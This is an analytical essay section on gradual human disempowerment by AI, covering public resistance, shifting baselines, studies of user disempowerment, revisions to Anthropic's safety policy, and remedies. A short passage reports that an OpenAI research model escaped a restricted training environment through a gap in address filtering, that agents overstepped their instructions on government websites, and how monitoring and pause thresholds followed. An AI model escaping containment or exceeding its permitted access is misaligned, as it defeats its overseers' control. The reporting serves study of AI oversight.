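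Kulveit and colleagues respond to the historical examples by arguing that AI weakens the means of resistance. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. A government with good enough AI surveillance could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on anyone, and would no longer have to worry that its police might side with the crowd.

Some historical evidence supports this reply. The Luddites didn't stop the power loom, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. His cases show that people resist disruptive technology, but not that they succeed. He also grants that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that suppressing the unrest might entrench the existing order.

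Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers have leverage while the economy and the state still depend on them. Jedlička's thermostat may work if they resist during that period, but the reply from Kulveit and colleagues looks much stronger if they wait until AI has replaced most of them.

### The vote against data centres

The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide some early evidence that people do at least react, which supports Jedlička on that point. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests over data centres, the large buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US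 data-centre capacity. Hashim also thinks that the Democrats' large victory makes a strong federal AI law much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

It is less clear how much voters cared about AI. A Republican polling firm found that only 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest figure for any issue. Yet in an NBC exit poll that Gage (2026) cites in *The AI factions*, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The figures probably differ because voters can name many major factors but only one top issue. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and the ballot measures. The measures may have mattered because people voted directly on something that most of them would not have raised on their own.

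Industry money achieved little in the election, which counts somewhat against the idea that AI companies will turn their wealth into political power. Leading the Future, a campaign group that received large sums from technology investors and OpenAI's president, lost the only competitive race it entered. But the industry's side spent much less than it could have. Gage lists $75 million in donations to Leading the Future from four people, yet puts the whole side's spending at $27.9 million. Groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. The election is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the industry outspends its opponents.

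Data centres were also an unusually easy target for voters, because each one is a large building in a particular place and a town can refuse it. There was no ballot measure on whether an insurer should let AI decide claims or a ministry should let it draft regulations, and gradual disempowerment would consist largely of decisions like these. Some voters seem to have sensed the broader change anyway. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at a *Newsweek* event that people weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. They felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", as Mills quotes him.

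None of this refutes Kulveit and colleagues, who expect resistance to weaken only as AI replaces people, and in 2026 the economy and the state still needed people. But it counts against any version of the story in which the public stays passive throughout. The new restrictions will face a harder test if they start to reduce jobs and tax revenue, or if companies build elsewhere. After the results came in, Elon Musk remarked that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Building in a neighbouring state or another country would be far easier, and Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work much less well when only some places adopt them.

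## Whether people and institutions notice slow change and act

A hypothetical organisation hands more of its decisions to AI every year. At first people can overrule all of the decisions, but that share falls by 2 percentage points a year. The managers set an alarm to sound when the share is 10 points below its average over the previous five years. In year 5 the share is 90% and the average over the previous five years is 96%, a gap of 6 points. The gap never gets larger, so the alarm never sounds, even though people can't overrule any decisions by year 50.

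If the share falls by *r* points a year and the average covers *w* years, the steady gap is

*r*(*w* + 1)/2,

because the years in the average lie (*w* + 1)/2 years back, on average. With a five-year window, the alarm misses any steady fall slower than about 3.3 points a year. The managers would need a nine-year window to catch a fall of 2 points.

An alarm that compares the share with its starting level sounds in year 5. A sudden fall of 20 points sets off both this alarm and the one that compares the share with a moving average. The moving-average alarm stops in the fourth year, even though the share has not recovered, because by then the average includes three years at the lower level.

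### How soon the weather stops being news

A shifting baseline, like the moving alarm, can keep people from noticing slow change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how far back Americans look when they judge whether weather is unusual. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted the posts about weather in each county and week. They compared local temperatures with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, the researchers could test whether people still commented on unusual temperatures after years of living with them.

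People soon stopped remarking on unusual temperatures that kept recurring. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the 1980s average drew extra comment at first, but not in counties that had experienced such cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to stop remarking on unusual heat in humid places even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The results suggest that people compare today's weather with the weather of two to eight years ago, giving the most recent of those years extra weight.

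If a place warmed steadily by 0.05 °C a year, people with this baseline would compare each year with a remembered temperature at most about a quarter of a degree cooler. Moore and colleagues applied the baseline to climate projections with high emissions. In these projections, the country warmed greatly over the century, but on average 26% of years were still cooler than people would have expected.

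People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted and no longer minded. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Unusual heat and cold still worsened that mood after five to ten years. Unlike the frog in the story, these people apparently still felt the temperature after they had stopped commenting on it.

The study measures what people post, not what they know or how they vote. It also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and fires. Its main lesson for AI is how fast a baseline can move. In Daniel Pauly's account of declining fish stocks, the baseline shifted as a new generation replaced people who remembered the old abundance, but the Twitter users adjusted in about five years. If people adjust to AI as quickly, they could reset their baseline several times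 during a 20-year loss of influence. However, many people may have no baseline to shift, because few see how an insurer or a ministry makes decisions, while everyone feels the weather.

### A slow subsidy and a frozen lake

Even people who notice a change may not respond to it. *How to subsidize contributions to public goods* (Offerman and van der Veen, 2015) tested whether people respond differently to quick and slow changes in a subsidy. A public good benefits everyone in a group, including those who pay nothing towards it, so people tend to contribute too little. The experimenters subsidised contributions and raised the subsidy either quickly or very slowly. Raising it to an intermediate level had a modest effect on contributions at both speeds. Raising it to a substantial level had a strong effect when the rise was quick, but only a modest one when it was gradual.

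This experiment is closer to the parable than the Twitter study is, because the experimenters controlled the speed of the change. It doesn't show why the slow rise had so little effect. People may not have noticed it, may have noticed but kept to a habit, or may have been waiting for each other. Many people contribute more only when they expect others to, and a sudden jump gives everyone the same cue at once. If that is the explanation, gradual change could stop people from acting together even when each has noticed it. This would matter a great deal for AI, where a firm or country that holds back alone may lose out. But the experiment offered people a reward for changing their behaviour, so it is weak evidence about how they respond to a slow loss.

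Presenting slow change differently may help people see it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people either a town's temperature records or records of whether its lake had frozen, with equally strong trends in both. Across experiments with 799 people, the lake group rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). A randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The researchers add in *Informing the Boiling Frog* that the lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, and that the results held with real records.

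A similar record for AI might show, year by year, whether a tax office could still do its work for a week without its AI systems. People might notice the first "no" more than a curve that had been falling for a decade. But a yes-or-no record can make a harmless change look dramatic, and it can hide a harmful one until late. A lake in a very cold place, for example, keeps freezing through many years of warming. Liu and colleagues measured how serious people thought the change was, not whether they acted on it.

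### A thermometer for human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, and governments could compare both with a fixed starting year. Neither measures control directly. AI could produce half of GDP while managers still overrule it, and a decision might count as human even if the manager signs whatever the AI drafts.

The bullfrog experimenters tested each frog more directly by turning it onto its back. An organisation could run a similar test by switching off an AI system for a day, or reversing a sample of its decisions, and recording how well the staff cope.

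The most detailed measurements so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. The researchers consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user.

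Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for romantic messages that were ready to send, and apparently sent them with few or no changes. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

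Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect the problem would mistake its growth for an improvement.

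People's own sense of control may be no more reliable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and linked their habits to the agency they felt they had gained. Someone who sends a polished message written by a chatbot may well feel more capable, even if their own writing has not improved.

The Claude figures are rough. The AI ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Single conversations also can't show whether someone gradually stops making decisions over a year. A person could even have accurate beliefs and act on her own values in an economy that no longer needed her, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two problems. Teams of people and AI may outcompete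 people working alone, and if the people in those teams mostly defer to the AI, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

### Nine versions of a safety policy

Rules meant to control AI can also change step by step. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023 and has documented the changes to it since then. The first version set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

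The table compares each revision up to July 2026 with both the previous version and the first. It draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Change from the version before | Compared with version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthens the testing interval from three months to six, relies less on fixed tests, adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Keeps the promise to hold back unsafe models, loosens the testing rules |
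| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold, splits the AI research threshold in two, drops a promise to define the next level's tests early | Keeps the promise, has more thresholds |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from one security standard | Keeps the promise, narrows some security commitments |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces the unconditional promise with public goals and conditional promises, adds regular risk reports | Drops the unconditional promise, requires much more public reporting |
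| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause | As in 3.0 |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets an oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | As in 3.0, with stronger oversight |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises a weapons threshold and the rules for updates between reports | As in 3.2 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold, lets fewer staff see full risk reports, requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | As in 3.2, with a narrower trigger for the conditional promises |

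Each revision in 2024 and 2025 looks like routine maintenance when compared only with the version before it. Anthropic said that testing every three months had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. It excluded insiders from the security standard because it thought misuse of the relevant models was more likely to come from users bypassing safeguards than from stolen copies. In an October 2024 note on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company also admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed some of them to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

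The central promise was still in place in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 made that commitment conditional. Anthropic's reason was that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious rivals have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them. It also says it may pause in other circumstances.

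The largest change came in a single rewrite that anyone who read the public announcement could see, so it doesn't fit the parable very well. It fits the competitive version better, in which no frog wants to be the only one to leave.

Version 3.4 has a better example of a small step. One test for crossing the AI research threshold is whether automation has roughly doubled the speed of AI progress. Anthropic decided that AI would not meet this test if it only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without it. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady pace need not lead to. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply and when it must seek outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, so a technical clarification can postpone these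 safeguards too.

A company might make the same change to a safety policy because it has learned something or because its commitment is eroding. After missing a three-month deadline for testing, Anthropic doubled the interval to six months. If rushed tests are worse, that was a lesson that would have held even if the tests had been on time. But the company could also have hired more testers and kept the deadline. A change looks more like learning when the company can name something it found out, when another safeguard serves the old one's purpose, and when some lessons make the policy more demanding.

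Some of the revisions reflect lessons that put more demands on Anthropic, such as the extra capability thresholds and the new powers for the oversight trust. Version 3.0 does less well by these standards. It requires Anthropic to tell outsiders more through risk reports, but it weakens the promise that could have forced the company to stop a training run. Anthropic did not say it had found the promise unnecessary. It said that keeping the promise alone might make the world less safe, which may be right but is an argument about rivals.

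Anthropic now says it will strive not to lower its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The company judges its own reasons for lowering a goal, but it has promised to keep its old goals online, so outsiders can at least compare them with the new ones.

### A pause after an escape

Companies can act quickly when something goes wrong on a particular day. On September 20, 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI escaped from a restricted training environment. It had found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and described its new precautions that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

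In the same month as the escape, OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its AI agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This was its second pause in three months.

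OpenAI now trains these models without internet access, and monitoring software stops a job if a model gets online anyway. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that the company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the condition *T* + *rt* < *L*, *t* is the time people need to respond. The quick halt makes *t* very short for a runaway training job, but it might be years for a ministry whose staff had forgotten how to work without AI.

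Unlike a slow transfer of authority from people to AI, the escape had a date, a cause that engineers could find, and a repair that OpenAI could make by itself. OpenAI did stop while its rivals kept going, so competition doesn't rule out every unilateral pause. But a pause of less than two weeks was a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended one in Anthropic's first policy might have been. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, and repeated incidents could become so routine that the public pays little attention to them.

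### Remedies and what they cost

A fixed baseline is easy to set but causes problems later. In the invented organisation, the alarm that compares the share with 100% sounds in year 5 and every year afterwards, even if people have handed over only trivial decisions. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. Baselines also go out of date. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards once an AI could copy itself and adapt without human help, but the company later decided that the level of ability it had in mind didn't justify them. An organisation that resets its baseline for good reasons can still publish every later result compared with the original.

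Thresholds set in advance put Warren Quinn's advice about the shock machine into practice. OpenAI adopted one in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run at once. Nobody has to prove that the danger is real before the run is stopped, so false alarms will sometimes stop expensive runs. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

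A threshold for human influence would be much harder to choose, because people have not agreed on what to measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might give people more time, but would not stop them from handing more and more authority to systems that already exist.

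Scheduled reviews make people look for change even when nothing has alarmed them, but a review's baseline can shift too. If the invented organisation compared each year only with the last, it would find a fall of 2 points every time and might reasonably call it minor. Anthropic found that frequent reviews also take up time that staff need to improve their tests. It now plans a risk report every three to six months and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. That check doesn't cover results, so Anthropic could pass it even if the procedures had become too weak.

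Reversible steps help when the other remedies fail, because they delay the point of no return. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to work without its AI systems, and practise doing so a few times a year. It would have to keep paying people for work that AI could do more cheaply, and the extra cost would grow as AI improved. A business that did this alone would have higher costs than its rivals, so reversibility probably needs a rule that binds them all, much as regulators require every bank to hold capital against losses that may never come.
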